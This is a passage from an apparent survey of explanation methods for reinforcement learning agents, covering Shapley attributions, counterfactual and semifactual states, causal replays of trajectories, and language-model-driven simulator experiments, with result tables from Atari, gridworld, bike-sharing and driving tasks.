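The largest tests used Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the last with at least 280 billion states. The characteristic model took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates to train and the Shapley model 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. This shows that training is stable and practical at that size, but not that the scores are right, because nobody can calculate the exact scores for comparison. As the paper points out, a low error for the Shapley model means only that it agrees with the characteristic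 model, which may be wrong. In one position from the largest game, the features with the highest scores came from the three guesses that were enough to work out which letters the code contained, and empty rows scored close to zero. These scores are plausible, but the taxi episode is a reason not to treat that as confirmation that they are right.

The Shapley model can also be trained without the characteristic model. Each time training requires v(C), the method picks one random state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. A single sample is a very noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many updates. On the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using the exact values of v.

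Another difficulty is that explanations go out of date while an agent is still learning. For every update of the agent, the researchers updated the explanation models 1, 2, 10 or 50 times. With one or two updates, the errors rose sharply when the agent's play suddenly improved. With 10 or 50, they stayed fairly low. Explanations can therefore keep up with a changing agent if the explanation models are trained much more often than the agent.

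All these experiments used games and grids with a limited number of states. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so there are no matching states to average over. Applying the method there would first require learning a model of which images are likely given the visible part, a problem the paper leaves open.

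## Counterfactual states, or what would have had to differ

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and choosing among them requires a measure of how much two situations differ. The methods below vary mainly in the measure they use.

### The closest world and the smallest change

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of counterfactual statements in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. He analysed them using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. These worlds resemble the actual world more or less closely. Roughly, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

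The statement "if the door had been open, the robot would have gone direct" is about the morning when the door was closed and the corridor was empty. In some possible worlds where the door is open, a person is standing in the corridor and the robot takes the detour. Those worlds don't make the statement false, because a world that differs only in the door is closer to the actual one. Lewis thought closeness was vague and shifted with context, and he gave no formula for it, so anyone who wants a computer to find counterfactuals has to supply one.

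In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell adapted the idea to automated decisions such as the refusal of a loan. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, quote their definition. In substance, a program returned score y because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values while everything else stayed the same, it would have returned score y′. Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow. Wachter and her co-authors start from the result a person wants and look for the smallest change to the input that produces it:

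minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the actual input, x′ the altered one, f the program and d a distance. In practice they replaced the strict condition with a penalty and minimised

L(x′) = λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where λ sets how much the output matters compared with the distance. For the robot, let f be the probability of going direct, let y′ be 1, and let d be the number of readings that change. Opening the door costs 1. Changing nothing costs λ. If λ is 10, the open door wins, but if λ is 0.5, the cheapest answer is to change nothing, and the method returns the original state as its own counterfactual.

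For a policy π that chooses action a in state s, the problem becomes

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

A solution s′ is a *counterfactual state*, and a′ is Miller's foil, the action somebody expected instead of a. If nobody has named a foil, a′ can be any action other than a.

With three readings, one can solve this by trying every combination. With images, a direct search tends to find an *adversarial example*, in which pixel changes too slight for anyone to notice flip the neural network's output. This meets the definition of a counterfactual, but a person learns nothing from it. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried an existing method that works on pixels. Even after they searched at length for good settings, it produced Atari frames that were either identical to the original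 or full of visible "snow".

Another approach was to look up a real frame. It searched 25 million recorded frames of play for those where the agent acted differently, then picked the one whose representation in the agent was most similar to the original's. Many of the retrieved frames were far from the original, with aliens added or missing all over the screen, or with the game just reset. A useful method therefore has to generate a new frame that is close to the original and still looks like the game.

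### Drawing the frame that goes with another action

Olson and colleagues split a trained agent's network into two parts. The first part, A, turns the screen s into 256 numbers, z = A(s), which form the agent's *latent representation*, its internal summary of the screen. The second part, the last layer π, turns z into action probabilities. The researchers then train several more networks on frames from the agent's play.

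An encoder E compresses each frame into 16 numbers, and a generator G rebuilds the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The plan is to change the probabilities and see what frame G produces. But if G is trained only to rebuild frames, its output does not depend on the probabilities, because the 16 numbers are enough to rebuild the frame.

The remedy is a discriminator D, which is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers. The researchers train E to keep D as uncertain as possible, so the 16 numbers lose the information that bears on the choice of action, and G has to get it from the probabilities. Earlier work had used the same method to separate a flower's colour from its shape, so that a generator could redraw the flower in another colour. If the pressure on E is too strong, the frames become unrealistic, and if it is too weak, they hardly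 change when the action does.

It remains to choose the new probabilities. Giving action a′ a probability of 1 doesn't work well, because the agent rarely produces anything so extreme and G then draws unrepresentative frames. Olson and colleagues instead move through the agent's latent space until a′ becomes likely. That space has gaps, points that correspond to no real frame, so they first train another pair of networks, E_w and D_w, to map z to a more compact space of 128 numbers and back. Gradient descent there finds the point z_w that minimises

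‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term keeps the point near the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The resulting point is decoded into action probabilities, and G generates s′ from these probabilities and the 16 numbers from the original frame.

This is Wachter's method with a different distance measure. Two frames count as close if the agent represents them similarly, even if many pixels differ.

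Some of the results are easy to interpret. In Space Invaders, an agent that was moving left and shooting would have moved right if one alien had been missing. In Q*bert, where a character changes the colour of cubes by hopping on them, the agent would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the cube up and to the right. Other results contain errors, such as a Seaquest frame with two submarines, although no training frame had more than one. Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 to 6. Generated frames averaged 4.00, compared with 4.97 for real frames and 1.93 for frames from a simplified version of the method. Olson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between generated and real frames, but given the gap of almost a full point, this is weak evidence that they are equally realistic.

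A more serious weakness is that the training never tests what the agent would do in s′. The search finds a point in latent space where a′ is likely, and G generates a frame from that point, but the agent may represent the frame quite differently. Olson and colleagues argue against scoring a frame by the probability the agent gives to a′, because that probability can also be high for adversarial examples and for images nobody would mistake for the game. This is a good reason not to use the score alone, but the explanation is still false if the agent does not choose a′ in s′, however good the frame looks.

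### Translating states from one action to another

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) builds the other action into the training more directly. It sorts states into classes by the action the agent takes in them, then treats the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. It adapts StarGAN, an existing network for translating among several classes. The generator G(s, a′) redraws state s as a member of class a′. The discriminator learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent takes in a frame.

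The generator's loss has three parts. One is large when the discriminator recognises the frame as fake. Another, −log D(a′ | G(s, a′)), is large when the discriminator does not expect action a′ in the new frame. The third,

‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

translates the frame to the new action and back again and adds up the differences from the original. A generator that rearranges things irrelevant to the action will find it hard to put them back, so this term discourages needless changes.

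The method needs only a record of states and actions, so it works without access to the agent's network. However, the generator trains against the discriminator's imitation of the agent rather than the agent itself, and the imitation can be wrong.

The recorded frames also need to be varied and balanced, since a trained agent keeps revisiting the same states and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time to add variety, discarded the random actions, removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. When they skipped these steps for one Pacman agent, the share of counterfactual frames that changed its action as intended fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

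### Four measures of quality

Researchers judge counterfactual states mainly by four properties.

*Validity* is the share of generated states in which the agent really does choose a′.

*Proximity* measures how little the features change on average. For an image with n colour values between 0 and 255, Huber and colleagues define it as 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255n), so an unchanged image scores 1.

*Sparsity* is the share of features that stay exactly the same. Some papers use the term for the share that changes, so a high score can be good or bad depending on the paper.

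*Plausibility* is whether the state could occur. For a classifier, one can compare a counterfactual with the training data, though Gajcin and Dusparic found that even for classifiers there is no common understanding of what makes an example realistic. An agent usually has no fixed training set, so experimenters write rules instead, such as that a grid must contain exactly one agent and that walls can stand only in certain squares.

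Huber and colleagues compared their method with Olson's on five agents. Three played Pacman with different rewards. One was rewarded with the normal game score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, one only for eating power pills, and one for each step it survived. The other two were Olson's Space Invaders agents, one of which received input that did not show its ship.

| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Values unchanged, Olson's method |
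|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, normal score | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Pacman, power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Pacman, survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The Pacman agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent choosing at random would pick a′ in 20 per cent of cases in Pacman and 17 per cent in Space Invaders. In four of the five rows, Olson's method does no better than chance or only slightly better. GANterfactual-RL does much better, but the agent still does not choose a′ in 30 to 54 per cent of its frames.

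The test may be slightly unfair to both methods. These agents use the last four frames to detect motion, but the methods generate only one, so Huber and colleagues gave the agent four copies of it. Four identical frames show a game in which nothing moves, which the agent rarely encounters during play.

The proximity scores are less informative. They all lie between 0.992 and 0.998, with GANterfactual-RL scoring slightly higher for every agent. In a frame of 160 by 160 pixels, an alien of 10 by 10 pixels covers 0.4 per cent of the area, so removing it leaves a proximity of at least 0.996, and a slight change to every pixel could produce the same score.

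### Distance in actions

Both methods measure distance between representations of single moments, whether in pixels or in latent space. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this suits classifiers but not agents, because an agent gets from one state to another only by acting. Two states that look almost the same can be many actions apart, and two that look very different may be only a few actions apart. For example, moving an agent to the other side of a long wall changes only one coordinate, but the agent may have to walk all the way round to get there. Some changes are impossible however small they look, such as moving the goal in a game where the goal is fixed.

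They care about this because they see a counterfactual partly as advice. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have secured the loan can try to earn more, but she wastes her time if she can't reach that income or if the bank changes its rules before she does. For an agent playing StarCraft, the equivalent answer to "why didn't you attack?" is that it would first have to build an army.

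They also point out that things other than the features of the state could have differed, such as the agent's goal. Suppose an autonomous taxi takes a passenger on a longer route because it is on its way to collect somebody else. Saying that the taxi would have taken the shorter route if its current goal had been to deliver this passenger explains the decision better than any change to the road. Existing methods vary only the features of the state, so they can find this explanation only if the goal is one of those features.

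*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) turns the argument about distance into a method. It searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to a state x′ in which the agent would choose a′. It scores each sequence in three ways, and lower scores are better.

*Reachability* is the number of actions:

R(x, A) = length of A

*Fidelity* is one minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions:

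F(x, A) = 1 − ∏ p(aₜ | xₜ)

The product runs over the steps of the sequence, and p is the action's share of the action values in that state, computed as in SARFA. Suppose an agent needs one of two keys to open a door and prefers the blue one. A counterfactual in which it fetches the red key and then goes to the door may be correct, but this agent would avoid that sequence, so the counterfactual gets a worse fidelity score.

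*Stochastic certainty* concerns chance events along the way:

S(x, A, a′) = 1 − P(the agent chooses a′ after A)

RACCER estimates the probability by running the sequence several times in a simulator (ten in the experiments) and counting how often the agent ends up choosing a′. The results tables label the score "stochastic uncertainty", which is a more sensible name because the formula gives a reliable sequence a low score.

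Suppose somebody asks why an agent didn't shoot, and two moves would line it up with its target. If those moves have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, then R is 2, the number of moves, and F is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. If a tree grows back and blocks the shot in one run out of ten, S is 0.1. RACCER rescales R to lie between 0 and 1, then adds the three scores, which were weighted equally in the experiments.

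Fidelity in this sense describes only how typical the route to x′ is. It differs from faithfulness, which is whether the explanation is true of how the agent decides. If the agent would choose a′ in x′, the counterfactual is true even with the worst possible fidelity score. Olson and colleagues use "fidelity" in another sense, for how much a generated frame looks like a real one.

The fidelity formula also has weaknesses. The shares are a reasonable measure of how good an action looks to the agent compared with the alternatives, but they aren't the probabilities that the agent will take it. The agents in these experiments were value-based, so the true probability of any action except the highest-valued one was zero. Fidelity also penalises long sequences a second time, because every extra step multiplies in another number below 1.

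### Searching the agent's future

RACCER finds the sequence by growing a tree of possible futures, with x at the root and an action on each branch. In each round it does the following:

1. Walk down from the root to a leaf, at each state preferring branches that have scored well so far, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried.
2. Try every action from that leaf in the simulator, sampling from the possible outcomes where chance is involved.
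3. Score the new states and pass the scores back up to the root.

After 300 rounds it discards every state in which the agent would not choose a′ and returns the best of the rest.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested it against GANterfactual-RL in two small games. In Stochastic GridWorld, the agent has to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five board where trees and walls can block the way and grow back. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid where ice sometimes keeps it from moving. They asked for 500 counterfactuals in the first game and 400 in the second.

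| Measure | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | GridWorld, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Validity of the answers | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| Realistic answers | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachability (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Fidelity (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
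| Stochastic uncertainty (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER scores much better on the last three rows, largely because of how the comparison was set up. RACCER optimises those three measures, while GANterfactual-RL does not model actions. The experimenters therefore had to search for GANterfactual-RL's states in a tree of the agent's possible futures, and they assigned the worst score, 1, to any they could not find. RACCER's states are also always valid and realistic by design, because it discards invalid states and takes its states from the simulator. The share of all requests that received a valid answer may be the fairest comparison. RACCER's share was 75 per cent in GridWorld and 81 per cent in Frozen Lake, compared with 58 and 46 per cent for GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images.

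Most of the requests that RACCER failed to answer had no possible answer. In GridWorld, 80 of the 123 failures concerned an action that a well-trained agent would never take in such a game, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. That leaves 43 real failures, or 8.6 per cent of the requests. Frozen Lake had 5 real failures, or 1.25 per cent.

Both methods had more trouble with agents that had received only a tenth of the training. In Frozen Lake, the validity of GANterfactual-RL dropped from 0.46 to 0.20. Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER's performance as comparable to before, and the quality of its answers was maintained, but it answered only 44 per cent of requests in Frozen Lake, down from 81 per cent. This matters because developers most need to debug partly trained agents.

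### When the best explanation is out of reach

Reachability is a better requirement for advice than for explanation. None of the delivery robot's actions opens the corridor door. If the simulator also keeps the door closed for the rest of the trip, RACCER will search 300 times and return nothing, although most people in the building want the explanation "if the door had been open, it would have gone direct". In a similar case from Huber and colleagues, a Pacman agent ignores the fastest path to a pill, and a frame without the nearby ghost shows that it would have taken that path if the ghost had been absent. This suggests that the ghost was the reason, whether or not the agent could have got rid of it.

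*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) partly answers this objection. Its definition allows changes that nobody controls, such as warmer weather in a farming task, if the environment could have produced them. It also distinguishes *forward* counterfactuals, which start from the present state, from *backward* ones, which start some steps earlier and lead to a different present. A backward search could find the open door if the caretaker sometimes closes it late.

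The thesis replaces the tree search with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of action sequences and repeatedly recombines, alters and ranks them. The tree search was impractical in two larger tasks, farming and motorway driving, where a single counterfactual could take up to an hour. In the two small games, Gajcin also looked for action sequences leading to the states that GANterfactual-RL had generated, and found one in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. This supports the claim that resemblance is a poor guide to whether a state can be reached, though failing to find a route within a few steps doesn't prove that none exists.

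Her own counterfactuals were close but not very typical. She reversed the scales for fidelity and certainty so that 1 became the best score. No version of RACCER scored above 0.16 for fidelity in three of the four tasks, or above 0.32 in the fourth. She explains that reaching a state where the agent would act differently often requires actions that the agent rates as inferior. In the farming task, certainty was only 0.25 to 0.28, so following the recommended sequence usually did not lead to the intended action.

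### Even if

A *semifactual* says that the decision would have been the same even if something had differed. For a policy, one looks for a distant state instead of a close one:

maximise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a

"Even if the battery had been full, the robot would have taken the detour" is a semifactual. It directly answers a caretaker who believes that a low battery causes the detours.

Distance alone is a poor criterion here too, because the most extreme state need not be the most informative. Gajcin gives the example of a medical program that prescribes the most aggressive treatment available. Learning that it would do the same if the disease were milder reveals a preference for harsh treatment, while learning that it would do the same if the disease were twice as severe is no surprise. She therefore requires a semifactual to be reachable, to be typical of the agent, to follow from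 an unexpected event, and to support the decision more strongly than the actual state does. Her algorithms for finding such states scored better than existing ones on measures of such properties, but her user study found no significant effect on people's understanding of the agent.

### Moving bicycles

Almost all of this work uses games and small grids, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) uses a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, which is closer to a working system. Self-adaptive systems are programs that change their own behaviour as conditions change. The agent observes five docking stations through 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. At each step it decides how many bikes to move, up to ten, and from where to where. It loses 100 points for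 each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves.

The researchers took 100 states in which the choice of action made a large difference and generated counterfactuals with GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of the states. But the researchers accepted any change of action, which is easy to achieve with so many possible actions. Sending seven bikes instead of eight counts as a different action, and a manager is unlikely to have asked about that. The thesis had reported that these methods struggle when there are many actions.

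GANterfactual-RL needed about 16 hours of training but then produced each counterfactual in less than a millisecond. RACCER needed no training but took 191 seconds per counterfactual with the tree search, and 35 or 71 seconds with the evolutionary versions. All of RACCER's states were plausible, whereas 18 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's broke a basic constraint of the system, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

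The number of changed features is a bigger obstacle to using any of these counterfactuals. GANterfactual-RL changed 69 per cent of the features on average, or about 26 of the 38. The tree search changed the fewest, at 31 per cent, or about 12. One reason may be that a real step in a bike-sharing system alters many readings at once, so a state only one or two actions away can differ in a dozen places. Searching by actions keeps the counterfactual possible, but it doesn't produce the short list of differences that Miller found people want from an explanation. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the people who run such a system could tell which of twelve changed readings made the agent act differently.

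## Counterfactual actions, trajectories and policies

A counterfactual state is one in which the agent would have acted differently. People may also want to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the state it was actually in or, if the run ended badly, which different actions earlier on would have prevented that. If an agent keeps doing something unwelcome, its developers may want the smallest change to the policy that would stop it. Questions about outcomes are harder than questions about the agent's choice, because the answer also depends on how the environment would have changed.

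### Replaying a morning

On the morning it met the cleaning trolley, the delivery robot found the door closed, took the detour, waited four minutes behind the trolley and arrived after nine minutes, for a return of 1. Would it have done better if it had tried the corridor first?

One can send a simulated robot towards the closed door many times and average the results. Trying the door adds two minutes to the detour, for a total of seven minutes and a return of 3. That seems better than 1, but the simulated trips had no trolley. If the trolley would have left at the same moment whatever the robot did, a robot that tried the door first would have reached it two minutes later, waited two minutes instead of four, and still arrived after nine minutes.

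| Return | Detour at once | Corridor first |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run, no trolley | 5 | 3 |
| Same morning, with the trolley | 1 | 1 |

Comparisons within either row are fair. The fresh runs show that the detour is the better choice when the door is closed, and the replay shows that the choice made no difference that morning. Comparing the real return of 1 with the simulated return of 3 mixes the rows and wrongly attributes to the detour a loss caused by the trolley.

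A *structural causal model* makes the replay precise. It has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its causes and from random noise. For a decision process, the equations are

Aₜ = g_A(Sₜ, Zₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = g_S(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

where S is the state, A the action, and Z and U the noise in the agent's choice and in the environment. Once the noise has definite values, a sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of states. Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction. One infers the noise from what happened, replaces the action, and recomputes everything that follows with the same noise. A fresh simulation skips the inference and draws new noise.

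### Models that fit the same data

The inference depends on the equations, which data may not determine. Suppose the building had two detours, east and west, each blocked by a trolley on half of all days. The robot goes east and finds that detour blocked. Would the west detour have been clear?

If the cleaners have one trolley and leave it in one detour or the other, the west was certainly clear. If they have two and bring both out on cleaning days, it was certainly blocked. If they place the two trolleys independently, there is a 50 per cent chance it was blocked. All three models give each detour a 50 per cent chance of being blocked, and each trip tests only one detour. The records therefore cannot show which model is correct, however many trips they cover and even if an experimenter picks the routes.

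Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, deal with this by choosing one class of model, the Gumbel-Max model, following earlier work by Oberst and Sontag. It computes the next state as

Sₜ₊₁ = the state s with the largest value of log P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) + Uₛ

Each possible state has its own noise term Uₛ, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, so each state occurs with exactly its known probability P. The model is appealing because it has *counterfactual stability*, which means that a different action can change the outcome from the observed state to another only if it raises the other state's probability relative to the observed state's.

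The two detours are equally likely to be blocked, so under the Gumbel-Max model the west would have been blocked too. That is right if the trolleys come out in pairs, but always wrong if there is only one trolley. If the west were blocked on only a quarter of days, its chance of having been blocked that morning would be 50 per cent under the model, compared with 25 per cent in a fresh run. Stability is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the mechanism, but the counterfactual answer then depends on that assumption.

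States that vary continuously, such as a patient's blood pressure, allow another approach. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, use *bijective* models, in which only one value of the noise could have turned the observed state and action into the observed next state. Solving the model's equation for the noise recovers that value, so the replay has a single result. The simplest such model adds the noise to a prediction. If it predicted five minutes for the detour and the robot took nine, the noise was 4. If it predicted seven minutes for trying the corridor first, that plan would have taken 7 + 4 = 11 minutes. The trolley's timetable gave nine minutes for the same plan. The additive model carries the whole delay over to the other plan because it has no equation for when trolleys leave.

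Recovering the noise does not guarantee the right counterfactual either. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a proof that, when the noise has several dimensions, two bijective models can fit unlimited data perfectly and still give different counterfactuals. They show that this cannot happen if each component of the state has its own noise term and equation, as in the models they use in their experiments. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both the actions and the results. This assumption fails if, for example, a doctor gives stronger drugs to patients who look ill in ways the record omits.

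A simulator avoids most of this difficulty because its equations are known and its random events can be stored. Reusing the random seed may not be enough, though. If a new action makes the program draw one extra random number, every later number goes to a different event, so the replay no longer reproduces the original run's random events.

### Showing the action not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, which explains an agent's choice by showing its consequences alongside those of an alternative. The agent drives a car on a simulated motorway. At every state the agent reaches, the program forces it to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps (seven in the study). The program then restores the saved state and continues with the preferred action. Viewers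 see both futures at once, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been had it taken the second-best action.

A full run produces far too many pairs to watch, so COViz can select those where the choice mattered most. It scores a state by comparing the ends of the two futures:

importance = | V(last state, chosen action) − V(last state, other action) |

V is the agent's own estimate of its return, so an agent that has never learned to assign a low value to a certain kind of crash will give both endings similar values. The summary will then leave out the states that the agent's developers most need to see. A low score can also mean that the agent made a poor move and recovered from it within the seven steps.

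The second-best action is only a guess at what the viewer expected. Amitai and colleagues argue that it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative, and they leave alternatives chosen by the viewer to future work. They concede that the method does not explicitly explain why the agent chose as it did. Viewers have to infer the agent's preferences from what it avoided.

### Dividing up the effect of one action

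When several agents act in turn, changing one agent's action affects both the environment and what the other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects. In its main example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with 82 per cent probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

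One can understand the division by imagining three runs:

1. In the actual run, the probability of success is 0, since the treatment failed.
2. The action at step 10 stays as it was, but from then on the clinician and the AI do what they would have done after the override. The probability is about 0.37.
3. The override happens and everything follows from it. The probability is 0.82.

The step from the first run to the second is the part of the effect that passes through later decisions, and it makes up 46 per cent of the total. The remaining 54 per cent passes through the patient's condition. The two parts always sum to the total because of how they are defined. A more natural way to measure the second part is to make the override and hold all later decisions as they were, but then the parts need not sum to the total, and in one of the experiments they didn't.

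Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the decision-makers' part of the effect between the AI and the clinician. For every group of agents, they calculate the effect when only that group responds to the override and the others act as they actually did. The AI's later recommendations account for 26.5 per cent of the total effect and the clinician's later choices for about 19 per cent. The researchers suggest that this division could help assign blame. A clinician who could not have predicted how the AI would respond might be held responsible for only the other 73.5 per cent of the effect.

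The method divides the part for patient states differently. A state scores highly if knowing its noise, together with the noise in the decisions made there, would greatly reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis case, the state at step 13 received nearly all of this part. The score shows where the prediction is uncertain, which may not be where the patient's outcome was determined. If the environment and the policies involved no chance, the method could not divide this part.

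The researchers then found 8,728 single actions in 600 failed treatments that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Adding up the separately measured effects of the clinician and the AI missed the joint effect by up to 95 per cent, whereas Shapley values always sum to it. As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less, the clinician's share of the effect fell to zero, as expected.

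A second experiment is harder to interpret. A language model acts as the planner for two robots in a small grid, and one robot disobeys its instructions by picking up a green object instead of a pink one. The planner responds by ordering delivery to the green location. The disobedient robot gets all the credit, and the planner scores zero because only the robots can change the environment directly. Any planner that only gives orders would score zero for the same reason.

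All these numbers depend on an assumption about the noise, called noise monotonicity, which makes the counterfactuals unique. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that this assumption is compatible with any transition probabilities and any policies. It is therefore widely applicable, but no record of the agents' behaviour can refute it. They propose calculating upper and lower bounds where the assumption is doubtful.

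### The fewest changes that would have helped

A person reviewing a failure usually doesn't know which action to question. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore search for the sequence of actions that would have given the best outcome while differing from the real sequence in at most k actions. Without this limit, the best sequence might differ at every step, and a doctor told to change every decision would learn little about where the treatment went wrong.

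Trying every sequence is slow. A run of 20 steps with five possible actions has 76,081 sequences that differ in three places or fewer. Dynamic programming avoids this by working backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average reward still obtainable from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. At each step there are two options:

- keep the real action, collect its reward, and continue with c changes
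- take the best other action, collect its reward, and continue with c − 1 changes

The larger total is h(s, r, c). Each average is over the possible next states, weighted by their counterfactual probabilities, which take into account what happened in the real run. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the run, k and the number of actions, and with the square of the number of states.

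The method produces a policy rather than a fixed list of changes because the inference leaves some uncertainty about the noise, so the best change at step 12 may depend on how the patient would have responded to the change at step 5. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data and on records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

Continuous states cannot be listed in a finite table. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They use A*, a search method that explores the most promising sequences first and discards those that provably cannot beat the best one found. To decide which to discard, they assume that two patients with similar vital signs, the same treatment and the same unobserved influences will develop similarly. The search returns the best answer if it finishes, and they report that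 it was fast on real intensive-care data.

The actions in both of these methods come from a fixed list. A dose of insulin can take any value, and a new sequence might change every dose slightly, so counting changes is no longer a sensible measure. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, add up relative changes instead:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

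The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Doubling a tiny dose adds about as much to the distance D as doubling a large one. The method then trains a policy to maximise G − λD, where G is the return and λ sets how heavily departures from the original doses are penalised. One trained policy can generate counterfactuals for a whole set of recorded runs, and it can be constrained to follow a doctor's rule in certain states. In an example covering one hour of glucose control, the real doses gave a return of 12.8, while a counterfactual plan gave 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. The plan also kept to a prescribed dose of 0.03 units whenever glucose was below 100 mg/dL.

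The method needs no causal model because it does not infer the noise in the real run. It starts from the same state and samples a new future, so a plan may score higher because of luck. The main measure is whether at least one of several generated runs beats the original, which does not rule this out. The baseline, which reruns the trained policy, can also produce successful "counterfactuals" by that measure.

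Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, look at both kinds of run. ACTER takes the last k actions before a failure, which the user defines, and searches for sequences that avoid it. Gajcin and Dusparic propose five criteria:

- *Validity*: the new actions avoid the failure when every random event happens as it did in the real run.
- *Proximity*: the new actions differ little from the real ones.
- *Sparsity*: few actions change.
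- *Stochastic uncertainty*: the new actions also avoid the failure when the random events vary. Despite the name, the formula gives the probability of success, so high is good.
- *Recency*: the changes come shortly before the failure, since people prefer to imagine changing recent events.

The farming example shows why validity is not enough. A plant died in sunny weather, and more water at the start might have saved it. Validity measures whether the plant would have survived in the same sunshine, while stochastic uncertainty measures how often it would survive across all kinds of weather. A sequence of actions that is valid but rarely works in other weather can explain this death, but it is poor advice for next season.

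For agents with a fixed list of actions, proximity is sparsity divided by k, so only four of the five criteria are distinct. ACTER uses an evolutionary algorithm to keep several sequences that trade off the criteria differently, instead of combining the criteria into one score. For example, one driver can learn that braking would have prevented a crash, and another that changing lanes would have. Gajcin and Dusparic also tested ACTER on users, and those results belong with the other user studies.

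### Letting a language model choose the experiments

All of these methods fix in advance which changes to try. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, which lets a language model choose the changes. When a user asks why a vehicle did something, the model sends commands to a driving simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, force one to carry out a manoeuvre at a given time, or query what a vehicle was doing. It drafts an explanation after each result, for up to ten rounds, and then writes a final one.

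In one scenario, a car moved into the left lane because another car had cut in ahead of it and was slowing down to turn. Given only a description of the scene, GPT-4.1 wrote that the other car had moved ahead and created space. In a sample run of AXIS, the model removed the other car and found that the first car then stayed in its lane. When the model instead forced the first car to stay behind the other, the trip became slower and less safe. The explanations written after such experiments gave the correct cause.

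Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, replaced human judges. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action.

| Model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, AXIS | Goal predicted, alone | Goal predicted, AXIS | Action predicted, alone | Action predicted, AXIS |
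|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
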